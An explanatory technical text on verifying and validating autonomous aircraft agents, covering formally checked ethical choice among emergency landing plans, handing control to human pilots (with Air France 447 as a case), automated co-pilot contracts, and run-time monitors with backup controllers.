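Several members of the aircraft group later extended this kind of comparison to physical trials, with a robot instead of an aircraft. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that picks up an object and hands it to a person. The robot lets go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers measured how often the handover succeeded in a probabilistic model in PRISM, in a simulator and with a real robot.

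| Evidence | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| PRISM model | Almost 100% |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Physical trials, 10 people with 10 attempts each | 88% |
| Adjusted simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |

The PRISM model used a guessed accuracy of 95% for each sensor. It let the robot keep checking for up to 100 seconds, so an occasional wrong reading hardly mattered. But the researchers had not considered that the robot might drop the object until they watched the simulation, where this happened in about a fifth of the runs. In a separate test, the real robot lost its grip only three times in 100.

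The trials with people revealed other problems. Of the twelve failures, seven happened because the robot did not register a gentle pull, three because it misjudged where the person's hand was, and only two because it lost its grip. The researchers had set a target of 95% for use in manufacturing, which the robot met in the PRISM model but not in the physical trials.

The close match between 88% and 87.8% is weaker evidence than it looks. Webster and colleagues adjusted the simulator using the same trials, partly by trial and error, so those trials could not test it independently. They acknowledge that the simulator was less accurate for individual causes of failure than for the overall rate. A sample of 100 attempts also has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The disagreements were more informative because each one led the researchers to something missing from a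 model. They warn that a disagreement can also come from a badly written requirement or a fault in a tool.

Other researchers are trying to make such comparisons more systematic. *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022) proposes exact rules for when a proof and a simulation of an autonomous vehicle count as evidence for the same claim. *IDDMBSE* (2026) describes a framework that derives proofs, experiments and run-time checks from a shared system model, which should reduce the risk that one method omits something another includes.

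*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes software flown on NASA drones that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying it, engineers both proved that the generated code was correct and used randomised tests to look for crashes and excessive use of time or memory.

Trials of an avoidance manoeuvre are harder to arrange, because engineers would not deliberately fly two aircraft towards a collision. They could test the agent's response and the resulting turn by flying the real aircraft against a simulated intruder, and test the sensor on real aircraft passing at a safe distance. Neither trial would cover the whole sequence from detection to avoidance, so engineers would still need a model to connect the two.

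## Choosing the least harmful action in an emergency

An aircraft that runs low on fuel with no airfield in reach may have no lawful place to land, because every open space nearby has people, vehicles or power lines in it. When every option breaks some rule, the agent has to decide which violation is least bad. An exception to a single rule, such as turning left to avoid an intruder that banks left, does not help with that decision.

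### When the agent runs out of plans

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, built a prototype for this situation called Ethan, which they developed between 2013 and 2016. Ethan extends Gwendolen, the language of VEC123's Executive. In normal flight, the agent uses plans that engineers have already checked against the Rules of the Air, and the designers assume that these are ethical. Ethan does something different only when no plan applies or every applicable plan has failed:

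1. The agent records each plan it tries for a goal and does not try it again for that goal.
2. When it has no plans left, it sends a route planner its goal and the ethical principles that matter in the current flight phase.
3. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the principles it might violate.
4. The agent tries the plan with the least serious violations. If that fails, it tries the next.

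The planner receives the principles that apply but not the agent's ranking of them, because the designers thought an operator might want to keep the ranking private. For each scenario, they wrote a small program that returned a fixed list of labelled plans, rather than connecting a real planner.

Ethan lets the agent violate a constraint when it has no better choice. The "ethical governor" that Arkin and colleagues designed for military aircraft, by contrast, blocks any action that breaks a constraint. An aircraft in flight has to do something, so a governor that blocked every option would leave it without a plan.

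### Principles, policies and the comparison rule

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, restate the project's two main definitions. An *ethical principle*, written Eφ, means that the agent considers it unethical to make φ false or let it become false. If φ is "nobody is harmed", the agent considers it unethical to harm someone or let someone come to harm. An *ethical policy* is a finite set of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate each one. The ranking covers every pair of principles, although two can tie.

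A principle such as "do not harm people" is too general for a planner to apply directly. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. Ethan therefore stores concrete versions of each principle for each flight phase, written E(c, φ, i), where c is the phase, φ is the thing to avoid and i is the rank, with higher numbers for worse violations.

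Plan p₁ is more ethical than plan p₂ if either of these conditions holds:

- p₂ violates a principle with a higher rank than any that p₁ violates.
- At some rank, p₁ violates fewer principles than p₂, and the two plans' violations match one for one at every higher rank.

If neither plan is more ethical than the other, they are equally ethical. The first condition as printed in the paper has a misprint that compares p₂'s violations with each other, so it could never be true. The agent compares the two plans rank by rank, starting with the most serious violations, and prefers the plan with fewer violations at the first rank where they differ.

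### An emergency landing with three options

In one scenario, the agent receives a low-fuel alert and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner returns three options. The table shows which principles each option would violate, with each principle's rank in brackets.

| Option | People (5) | Critical infrastructure (4) | Objects on the ground (3) | 500-foot rule (2) | Own aircraft (1) | Order |
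|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty public road | | × | | × | | 1st |
| Field with overhead power lines | | × | × | × | × | 2nd |
| Field with people in it | × | | | × | | 3rd |

The road and the power-line field are equal at ranks 5 and 4. At rank 3, only landing in the power-line field risks hitting objects on the ground, so the agent chooses the road. The field with people comes last, although it violates only two principles and the power-line field violates four. Dennis and Fisher's 2024 account also includes an empty field, which violates no principles and would come before all three.

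No change to the ranks could make the agent prefer the power-line field to the road, because landing in that field violates every principle that landing on the road does, plus two more. Its choice of the road depends on only one judgement, that harming people is worse than damaging infrastructure. If those two ranks were swapped, the agent would land in the field with people.

The labels matter more. If the planner notices a car on the road and adds the risk of hitting a person, the agent chooses the power-line field and ranks the road last, behind the field with people. The road and the field with people now each violate the rank 5 principle once, but the road also endangers infrastructure. If the power-line field were unavailable, the agent would land in a crowd rather than risk hitting one driver, because Ethan checks whether a plan violates a principle, but not how serious the violation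 is or how many people it affects.

Broader labels can also remove a distinction between options. The 2024 account has only four general principles, covering people, animals, the aircraft itself and property. Under these principles, the road and the power-line field are both labelled only as damage to property, so the policy gives no reason to prefer either.

Another scenario shows how easily a ranking can go wrong. An aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up on the runway, while a crewed aircraft is crossing ahead. Turning left would damage the aircraft and some runway lights, turning right might hit a member of staff, and going straight on might hit the other aircraft. In the text, a collision with the crewed aircraft ranks as worst, at 4, and the agent turns left. But the program printed beside the text numbers the same principles in reverse, with the crewed aircraft at 1. An agent using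 those numbers with the published comparison rule would go straight on, towards the crewed aircraft.

### What the model checker established

Dennis and colleagues verified a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The agent first turns right, as the rules require, but the intruder matches the turn. The planner then offers three more plans.

| Plan | Principles at risk |
|---|---|
| Turn left | φ1, the turn-right rule (rank 2) |
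| Return to base | φ4, do not collide with aircraft (rank 4) |
| Emergency landing | φ2, the 500-foot rule (rank 2); φ3, do not collide with objects on the ground (rank 3); φ4 |

In the example, the agent turns left, a plan without a collision label, but the intruder matches that turn too and the danger remains. The agent then escapes by returning to base, a plan with a collision label.

The researchers used AJPF to check every case in which these plans could succeed or fail. They verified four properties, one for each principle. The property for φ3 is

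□(B concern(φ3) ⇒ B others_violate([φ3, φ4]))

Whenever the agent believes its chosen plan violates φ3, it also believes that every other untried plan violates φ3 or φ4. Together, the four properties mean that the agent acts on a plan that violates a principle only when every remaining plan violates one at least as serious. Each check explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

Verifying these four properties does not quite prove that the agent always picks the best plan. Suppose turning left has failed and the agent chooses the emergency landing instead of returning to base. Both plans risk a collision with an aircraft, so all four properties would still hold, even though the landing has two further violations. Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties could establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice. Dennis describes a more direct check in *Explicitly Ethical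 Agent Reasoning*. It used unnamed plans with every combination of violations and confirmed that the aircraft always selected the least unethical one. A third check fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available, and the aircraft landed on a road only if it had no field to land in.

These results concern only the agent's choice among the plans it receives. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, describe the chosen plan as the most ethical one available "to the best of its beliefs". They did not show that the labels were correct, that the planner had found the best option or that the ranking was right. If the planner overlooked an empty field behind a wood, the agent could land on the road and still satisfy every verified property.

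Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, suggest dividing the problem of labels among separate components. Each would assess one kind of consequence, such as safety or privacy, and pass the evidence to an "ethical arbiter" that makes the choice. Engineers could then test each component's accuracy separately from the arbiter's logic. The evidence could also include how severe and how certain a consequence is, which Ethan's labels leave out. The proposal makes the labelling problem easier to work on, but someone still has to build a component that can reliably predict who is in a field.

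### Rankings, expected harm and regret

A strict ranking treats a remote chance of hitting someone the same as a near certainty. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, including Dennis, acknowledge in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) that her earlier ranking method assumes each action has a known result.

The usual alternative is to minimise expected harm:

expected harm = sum over all outcomes of (probability × harm)

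Suppose the aircraft can land on a road, where it will certainly damage infrastructure but hurt nobody, or in a field, where it will damage nothing but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a person. If the damage counts as 1 unit of harm and hitting a person counts as 100, the field's expected harm is 0.1, and the agent should choose the field. If hitting a person counts as 10,000, the field's expected harm is 10, and the agent should choose the road.

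This method accounts for probability, but somebody has to decide how much damage equals a human life. Kolker and colleagues object to putting every outcome on one scale. If an injury counts as 10 and a death as 100, then ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, which they say is counterintuitive. Their objection has some merit, but a strict ranking accepts any amount of damage to infrastructure to avoid any chance of hitting a person.

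Kolker and colleagues use a different method, *hypothetical retrospection*, which comes from the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) had already adapted it for machines. The agent imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether it would have reason to regret the decision. An outcome counts against a plan if two things are true: another plan could have led to an outcome that was better by some principle, and that other plan was already the better bet by the same principle when the agent chose. Each such comparison is an objection. A plan's score is

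N(plan) = sum over its outcomes of (probability × number of objections)

and the agent chooses the plan with the lowest score.

In the landing example, the field has two possible outcomes. If the aircraft hits someone, there is one objection, because the road would have avoided it, so the field scores 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. The road has one outcome, damage, and both of the field's outcomes provide an objection to it, so the road scores 1 × 2 = 2. If the two principles are equally important, the agent chooses the field. If people come first, the method blocks both objections to the road because the road is safer for people. The road then scores 0, and the agent chooses it.

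| Method | Choice |
|---|---|
| Strict ranking, people first | Road |
| Expected harm, a person counts 100 times as much as the damage | Field |
| Expected harm, a person counts 10,000 times as much | Road |
| Hypothetical retrospection, principles equal | Field |
| Hypothetical retrospection, people first | Road |

The newer method still needs a judgement about priorities. If all principles count equally, it would choose the field even if the aircraft were 99% likely to hit someone there, since 0.99 is less than 2. If avoiding harm to people ranks first, it would choose the road however small the risk in the field. The method is more useful when the options differ in how likely they are to violate the same principle, which Ethan cannot represent.

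### When stakeholders disagree

Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of moral theories to the people who must approve the system, such as owners, regulators and those it affects, and expect them to disagree. Their method lets two theories share a rank when stakeholders have no preference or are unsure, but it cannot show which ranking is right. They tested it on the case of a man who has lost his insulin and could steal his neighbour's. The planner chose a plan that put her at some risk when his interests and hers ranked equally, and one that put her at no risk when hers ranked first.

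Dennis and Fisher argued in 2024 that even unanimous approval by stakeholders is not enough. Their example was a smart home that had to evacuate people from a fire at night. It followed the *principle of double effect*, which, among other conditions, forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10. They gave having the lights on a value of −1 because lights use electricity. People could leave in the dark only if the lights were turned on. The system therefore treated the lights as a bad means to a good end and did not evacuate the house.

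Each of those values looks reasonable on its own, so a stakeholder could easily have approved them. The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to fix the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a side effect of the lights being on, which would make the evacuation permissible.

They therefore recommend two kinds of check. One establishes that the program follows its policy, and the other tests the policy on scenarios where people know what should happen, such as evacuating a burning house or landing in an empty field instead of on a road. Such testing is a good way to find mistakes in a policy, but it cannot settle a true dilemma because, as they acknowledge, people disagree about the right answer. They also point out that small changes in how a dilemma is presented can change people's judgements.

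### NASA's Moral Compass

According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, the agency's Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) also uses a ranking, which puts human safety above property and property above the mission. The software may sacrifice an uncrewed aircraft to avoid a piloted one. Separate monitors detect the ground, other aircraft and other hazards, and two of them may call for turns in opposite directions. In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), project leader Mark Skoog says that each monitor then calculates how serious the consequences would be if it did not get control. A component called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor that calculated the more serious consequences.

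Ethan compares the violations that each plan might cause, whereas EVAA compares the dangers of ignoring each monitor. EVAA's comparison is simple enough for a split-second decision, but the monitor it selects could steer away from another aircraft and towards a hillside unless that monitor's own calculation also covers the ground. Skoog stresses that the architecture does not set the rules for weighing consequences. A regulator, or whoever has authority over the airspace, would supply them, and they could change as the aircraft flew from desert to city. According to a later account from NASA, the pandemic prevented the team from completing flight tests, but they tested the software, including its system for forced landings, extensively in simulators.

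Rules from several authorities may not fit into a single ranking. Dennis and colleagues foresaw this problem for an aircraft in two contexts at once. If one context ranks φ2 above φ1 and the other ranks φ3 above φ1, the agent cannot determine whether φ2 or φ3 is worse. SpaceWar reports on a newer framework for robots in which one rule can outrank another, be equal to it, or be impossible to compare with it. Regulators could set the basic rules, and manufacturers could add more.

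### Planning a landing by risk

*Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (Tekaslan and Atkins, 2026) replaces labels with measured risks. Its planner is for a Cessna 182, a light aircraft, whose engine has failed near Washington, D.C. The planner first scores the available runways, giving a weight of 0.5 to how easily the aircraft can reach the runway, 0.15 each to avoiding commercial airports and avoiding military airfields, and smaller weights to wind and runway size. It then searches for a gliding path that keeps the aircraft's time in busy airspace and over densely populated areas short.

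A simpler method builds paths from straight lines and turns. In 1,000 simulated emergencies, this method and the search both found a path in 963, and the search had the lower combined risk in 697 of these (72%). One of the other cases shows the trade-off between risk to people in the air and risk to people on the ground. The risks are measured in seconds, weighted by how busy the airspace is or how many people live below.

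| Path | Air-traffic risk | Ground risk | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.32 | 148 | 14.0 |
| Simpler method | 5.6 | 27.6 | 7.6 |

The researchers' formula for the combined figures gives air traffic a weight of about 0.91 and ground risk 0.09. The simpler path scores better here, but the search path would score better if the air-traffic weight were above about 0.96. Tekaslan and Atkins chose the weight to balance the two scales, because the average air-traffic density in their data was much lower than the average population density, not to judge whether a mid-air collision is worse than a crash in a neighbourhood. The weight still affects who bears the risk, and Menon and Alexander (2018), in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems*, count such transfers of risk among the ethical questions in the design of autonomous systems.

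Time also limits which options the aircraft can consider. Tekaslan and Atkins allow three seconds for planning, roughly the time the aircraft needs to steady its pitch after the engine fails. They estimate a 36% chance that the search will finish within that time and improve on the simpler path's combined risk. A version of the search that guaranteed the lowest air-traffic risk took minutes. They also assume the aircraft can reach at least one runway, so their planner does not yet cover Ethan's choice between a road and a field.

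## Deciding whether to act alone or hand control to a human pilot

An agent that has no good options left, or can no longer rely on its sensors, could hand the aircraft to a human pilot. Autopilots already do this by disconnecting, but the aircraft is then safe only if the pilot can take over in time.

### Air France 447

On 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight in its 2012 final report. After more than three hours, the aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet. The captain had just left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections.

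| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The pilot flying takes the controls and pulls the nose up; the displayed speed falls from about 275 knots to 60 |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot announces that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot flying still pulls the nose up |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the aircraft is stalled and soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
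| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The crew had plenty of information but little explanation of it. The messages one co-pilot read out included the loss of automatic thrust and the change of control mode, both consequences of the speed failure. The crew never connected the missing speeds with the procedure for them, and never diagnosed the stall. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the recorded speeds became invalid and started again after the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

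It was reasonable for the autopilot to disconnect, because the speed readings were unreliable. Yet the aircraft was in steady flight, and all three speed displays agreed again after about a minute. Software that held the existing pitch and thrust for that minute would probably have given the crew time to understand the problem, although nobody knew then that the readings would recover.

### What must be true of the pilot

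Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, point out that safety assurance in aviation relies on automation being able to pass authority to a human, and that this becomes a problem as crews shrink. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, name three things a pilot needs in order to intervene: awareness of the situation, time to respond, and skill. An agent's rule for handing over could therefore be

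□(A handOver ⇒ (B pilotAware ∧ B enoughTime ∧ B pilotSkilled))

The hard part is forming those beliefs correctly. An agent can easily detect that a pilot has pressed a button or spoken, but a pilot can do either without understanding the situation. The pilot flying Air France 447 said "I have the controls" almost at once, though the crew had no idea what was wrong. A system that only waited for an acknowledgement would have received one, and the formula would have held.

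There are still good reasons to involve a human pilot. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions played a part in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. A programmer would have been unlikely to give an agent a plan for these uncovered malfunctions. But a pilot may be unable to help if the software that controls an eight-rotor aircraft's rotors fails completely.

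A pilot who has only been watching the aircraft is also poorly prepared to take control. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, Pritchett cites a 1951 report for the view that humans are poor monitors. Neogi and colleagues interpret the report as a finding only about *passive* monitoring. If they are right, designers can help by giving the pilot real decisions throughout the flight. More monitoring does not fully solve the problem, though. Pritchett's group simulated a day of drone deliveries with five vehicles, sixty flights and one failing battery. Every monitoring scheme they tried added work, and none detected the problem perfectly.

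### An automated co-pilot

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) designed an agent to share the work with a pilot on board. They wrote it in Soar, a system for building agents from rules that pair conditions with actions, and tested it on a simulated tilt-rotor aircraft. They based the way it works with the pilot on *crew resource management*, the training that teaches airline pilots to work together. The agent waits for the pilot to acknowledge important information, and the pilot always has the final decision.

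| | Unreliable sensor | Aborted landing |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Tall buildings disturb the GPS signal | A damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad |
| Who notices | The agent, by comparing GPS with two other position sensors | The pilot |
| The agent's duties | Work out the correct position and warn the pilot | Find other landing sites and present the best one, with reasons |
| The pilot's duties | Agree or disagree that GPS is unreliable | Abort the landing, then accept the site or choose another |

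The researchers described the aircraft's components and their connections in AADL, a language for modelling embedded systems. They then used AGREE, an extension of AADL, to give each component an assume-guarantee contract. Unusually, the pilot was one of the components. In simplified form, the contracts for the first scenario are:

- Pilot: if the agent reported a sensor as unreliable in the last time step, answer "agree" or "disagree" in this one.
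- Agent: keep using the same sensor unless the pilot agrees that it is unreliable and another reliable one is available.

From these contracts, AGREE proved properties of the pilot and agent as a team. The most important one lists the only acceptable reasons for using an unreliable sensor:

unreliable sensor in use ⇒ (pilot disagreed ∨ sensor has only just become unreliable ∨ no reliable sensor was available in the last step)

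Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can impose requirements on a human as they can on software. The pilot's contract describes expected behaviour, which engineers can test in a simulator or partly enforce through the controls, for example by greying out the "abort landing" button when the aircraft is not landing.

Another proved property requires the agent to keep using the current sensor if the pilot disagrees with its warning. If the pilot wrongly insists on using GPS, the aircraft could therefore fly on with a false position without violating any contract.

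### When the pilot does not answer

The 2021 proof assumed that the pilot would always answer. In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) removed this assumption with AMASE, a tool that adds faults to an AGREE model. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis gives a delayed response as an example of the faults the project analysed. The fault in the 2025 model is simpler because the pilot does not answer.

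Two properties failed. The requirement that the pilot answer fails by definition. For the property about unreliable sensors, the tool returned a two-step counterexample. In the first step, sensor 1 is in use but unreliable, and the agent recommends sensor 2. In the second, the pilot has not answered, so the aircraft is still using sensor 1. Under these contracts, the aircraft keeps using sensor 1 whether the pilot has fainted or has considered the warning and rejected it.

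The researchers' agent therefore switches sensors by itself if the pilot does not respond within five seconds, provided that the error is "within a safety threshold". Elsewhere in the paper, "safety" means the range of serious errors, for which the agent always raises an alert. If it means the same here, the new rule would not cover the counterexample, whose errors fall in two lower ranges. The researchers tested the agent without pilot input in a flight simulator, but do not describe repeating the AMASE analysis with the five-second rule in the model. The design also needs a rule for a pilot who answers "disagree" after six seconds, when the agent has already switched.

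### Translating the agent and finding its faults

The contracts are useful only if the agent's program satisfies the agent's contract. AJPF could not check this directly because it runs agents written in BDI languages and this one is written in Soar, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote a translator from Soar to the input language of nuXmv, another model checker. Each Soar rule becomes a transition with the same conditions. The translated agent alternates between two states, one for selecting a rule and one for applying it. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing, with executions of up to 140 steps.

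The agent's inputs were restricted to match the simulated aircraft. Without these restrictions, nuXmv found impossible cases, such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle. It also found a case in which a faulty sensor recovered before the agent had diagnosed the fault. The second case is realistic, since a speed display on Air France 447 recovered after 29 seconds. If the restrictions exclude such recoveries, engineers should check them separately.

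The whole process, including simulation, exposed nine errors.

| Where the error was | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's design | 5 | It missed the pilot's choice after an aborted landing; it did not check that a replacement sensor was reliable |
| Translation | 2 | Some variables had the wrong type |
| Agent's requirements | 1 | Misplaced brackets in the rule for recommending a sensor |
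| Expected pilot behaviour | 1 | The pilot's choice of landing site came one time step too late |

The most worrying problem is the unchecked replacement sensor. The agent's contract required the check, and AGREE relied on that contract, but the program did not perform the check. A pilot could therefore have agreed to replace one faulty sensor with another. The translation errors are also a reason for caution about the checker, because one wrongly declared variable made properties pass that should have failed.

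The contracts and the program also used different concepts. For example, the Soar agent had no representation of a "recommended" sensor, so the researchers could check only the nearest equivalent of some requirements.

### Waiting, acting, or acting after a time limit

When something fails, an agent can alert the pilot and wait, act and inform the pilot, or ask and then act if no answer comes. The choice depends largely on time. Suppose the pilot needs *h* seconds to understand the problem and answer, the agent needs *a* seconds to act, and the aircraft will be in unavoidable danger after *d* seconds. A time limit *w* is useful only if

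h ≤ w ≤ d − a

If the pilot needs 20 seconds to respond, the agent needs 10 to act and danger is 60 seconds away, any limit between 20 and 50 seconds on how long the agent waits for the pilot works. If danger is only 25 seconds away, no limit works, and the agent has to act first.

| Response | Conditions that favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and wait | The aircraft is safe for now, and the pilot knows something the agent does not | Choosing a new landing site |
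| Act and inform | There is no time to ask, or the correct action is clear and easy to reverse | Avoiding another aircraft |
| Act if there is no answer | The pilot's judgement is valuable, but continued inaction would be dangerous | Replacing an unreliable sensor |

The autopilot on Air France 447 alerted the crew and disconnected. An agent waiting for a pilot to take over should keep controlling the aircraft as well as it can until the pilot has done so.

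If the software acts first, a sudden manoeuvre can surprise the pilot, who remains responsible for the result of a decision they did not make. If it asks first but sets a short time limit, the consultation can become a formality. Five seconds may be enough to approve a familiar sensor change, but a pilot on Air France 447 took 11 seconds to announce that the airspeed readings were lost, and the crew never found the right response.

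Frequent alerts could make pilots slower to respond to the one that matters. To address this, Ganeriwala and colleagues built an agent that learns which moderate errors a pilot wants to know about and always warns of serious ones. They trained it on scripted answers, so the experiment does not show how real pilots would respond.

### Takeover times and single-pilot flight

Recent European research gives some idea of how large *h* can be. Manufacturers have proposed letting one airline pilot fly the cruise while the other sleeps, and *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed the proposal for EASA, the EU's aviation regulator. Earlier research suggests that *sleep inertia*, the impaired thinking that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. EU guidance on short cockpit naps already recommends that pilots recover for 20 minutes before taking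 control.

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator. The resting pilot returned about two minutes after the call for help, then had to wait out a 15-minute recovery period before acting or joining in decisions. The researchers chose these times, so they don't measure how fast pilots recover. Even so, the total of 17 minutes is almost four times as long as Air France 447 stayed in the air after its autopilot disconnected.

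Most participants found the recovery rule hard to follow, and several called it unrealistic. In a separate simulator study for EASA, Rutten and colleagues report no effect of sleep inertia on how five crews handled an interrupted rest, but ten pilots are too few to rule one out. Crews also said they had difficulty working as a team again.

In the A350 trials, pilots who called their colleague early in a passenger's medical emergency had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the error after the second pilot returned. An agent should likewise call for help early, while it can still fly the aircraft safely.

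EASA's report, as quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025), concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two in today's cockpits, but it left open the possibility that better technology could change this. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, doubts that the new risks could ever be managed, though it has an interest in keeping two pilots. Rutten and colleagues say that to handle an unexpected change in airspeed as safely as two pilots, a lone pilot would need a system or procedure that helps choose and cross-check the response. A verified agent might provide some of that help, but the trials did not test one.

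Other researchers are trying to reduce the time a pilot needs. Stanford (2026) describes an evaluation, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School, of an AI "copilot" that helps pilots diagnose problems and respond faster in emergencies. Such a system would have to be accurate as well as fast, because a wrong diagnosis could make the handover worse.

### Remote pilots and lost links

A remote pilot can take over only while the radio link works, and the link adds delay. The pilot also cannot feel the aircraft move or look out of its windows. The override that Webster and colleagues assumed for VEC123 has the same limits, although ICAO guidance at the time called a remote pilot essential for flight near other civil aircraft.

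The override is outside their proof, because the system they checked does not explicitly include a pilot. Suppose a remote pilot takes over during cruise, begins an approach and returns control to the agent. If the agent still believes that it is in cruise, it may select the wrong plans. One solution would be to reset its flight phase to "unknown" after every override, so that it asks the vehicle subsystem for the current phase, as it does at start-up. Engineers could also check that the agent sends no flight commands while a person has control:

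□(B override ⇒ ¬A flightCommand)

If the link fails, the agent cannot alert the pilot and wait, so it needs to distinguish a lost link from a pilot who is slow to answer, for example by checking for a regular signal from the ground station. If the signal is present, the agent can use its normal time limit. If it is absent, the agent may hold its flight plan for a few seconds in case the link returns, as VEC123's designers suggested. It should do this only if the plan is still safe, and it has to turn if another aircraft is approaching head-on.

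A safety argument should therefore give the override limited credit. If the link is down 1% of the time, and its failures are independent of the aircraft's other faults, even a perfect remote pilot could prevent at most 99% of the accidents that would happen without one. The true figure could be much lower, since a single electrical failure might disable both the radio and the equipment the pilot needs to control.

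It would also fall if one person supervised several aircraft, an arrangement Neogi and colleagues discuss. They warn that operators can respond slowly when they have too little work and become overloaded when they have too much. A storm could leave several aircraft needing help at once, and all but one might have to wait. Pritchett told Aerospace America that under US rules, a remote pilot in command remains legally responsible for the flight however much of it is automated.

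## Monitoring the flight and switching to a backup controller

If the radio link has failed or the remote pilot is busy with another aircraft, only equipment on board can respond in time. A *run-time monitor* is software that watches the aircraft in flight and reacts when a stated condition no longer holds. It may give control to a backup controller or warn the agent that something the agent's designers relied on has changed.

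### A trusted controller behind an untrusted one

In *run-time assurance*, a monitor guards a controller that nobody has fully verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a filter between the primary controller and the machine it controls. The primary controller can be very complex, because safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are small enough to verify thoroughly.

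The best-known form is the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha. A typical Simplex system repeats these steps throughout the flight:

1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the aircraft safe if it took over after that command.
3. If it could, the command goes through.
4. If it could not, the backup takes over at once.
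5. When the aircraft is well inside the safety boundary again, the primary controller may resume.

The last step needs a stricter condition than the takeover. If both used the same boundary, the two controllers could swap control several times a second.

The monitor does not have to diagnose the fault. A programming error and a misread sensor lead to the same takeover, so the method can deal with some faults that nobody foresaw. The hard part for an aircraft is the backup, because an aeroplane cannot stop as a wheeled robot can and has to keep flying until it lands.

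Some monitors, called filters, adjust the primary controller's command instead of replacing the controller. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 500 feet, and the filter limits its descent each second to a tenth of its height above that floor. The aircraft may descend at 100 feet per second at 1,500 feet, at only 10 feet per second at 600 feet, and not at all at the floor. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) concerns filters of this general kind on the VISTA F-16, an experimental jet. Filters work well for continuous quantities such as descent rate, but a rational agent chooses between separate options, such as continuing or diverting, so the monitor usually has to accept or reject the whole choice. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) combines filtering and switching for learned controllers. A filter corrects individual commands, and a verified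 controller takes over if correction is no longer enough or the assumptions behind the learned controller fail.

ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard for such designs. ASTM International published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021 to aircraft in general. It describes how to confine a complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Engineers still have to work out the safety boundary for their own aircraft and persuade the regulator that it is right.

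Most monitors guard against immediate physical danger. An agent can also give an order that is harmless now but leaves the aircraft with too little fuel to land an hour later. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor for cars that checks whether a high-level command still allows the vehicle to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A similar monitor could check the routes that an aircraft's Executive accepts.

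### Choosing when to switch

The monitor has to switch while the backup can still succeed. For an aircraft approaching head-on, a simple rule is to switch when the distance between the two aircraft falls to

closing speed × (time to detect + time to manoeuvre) + safety margin

As an illustration, suppose the aircraft are closing at 506 feet per second, about 300 knots. The system needs 2 seconds to detect the danger and 20 to complete the manoeuvre, and the aircraft must stay 500 feet apart:

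506 × (2 + 20) + 500 = 11,632 feet

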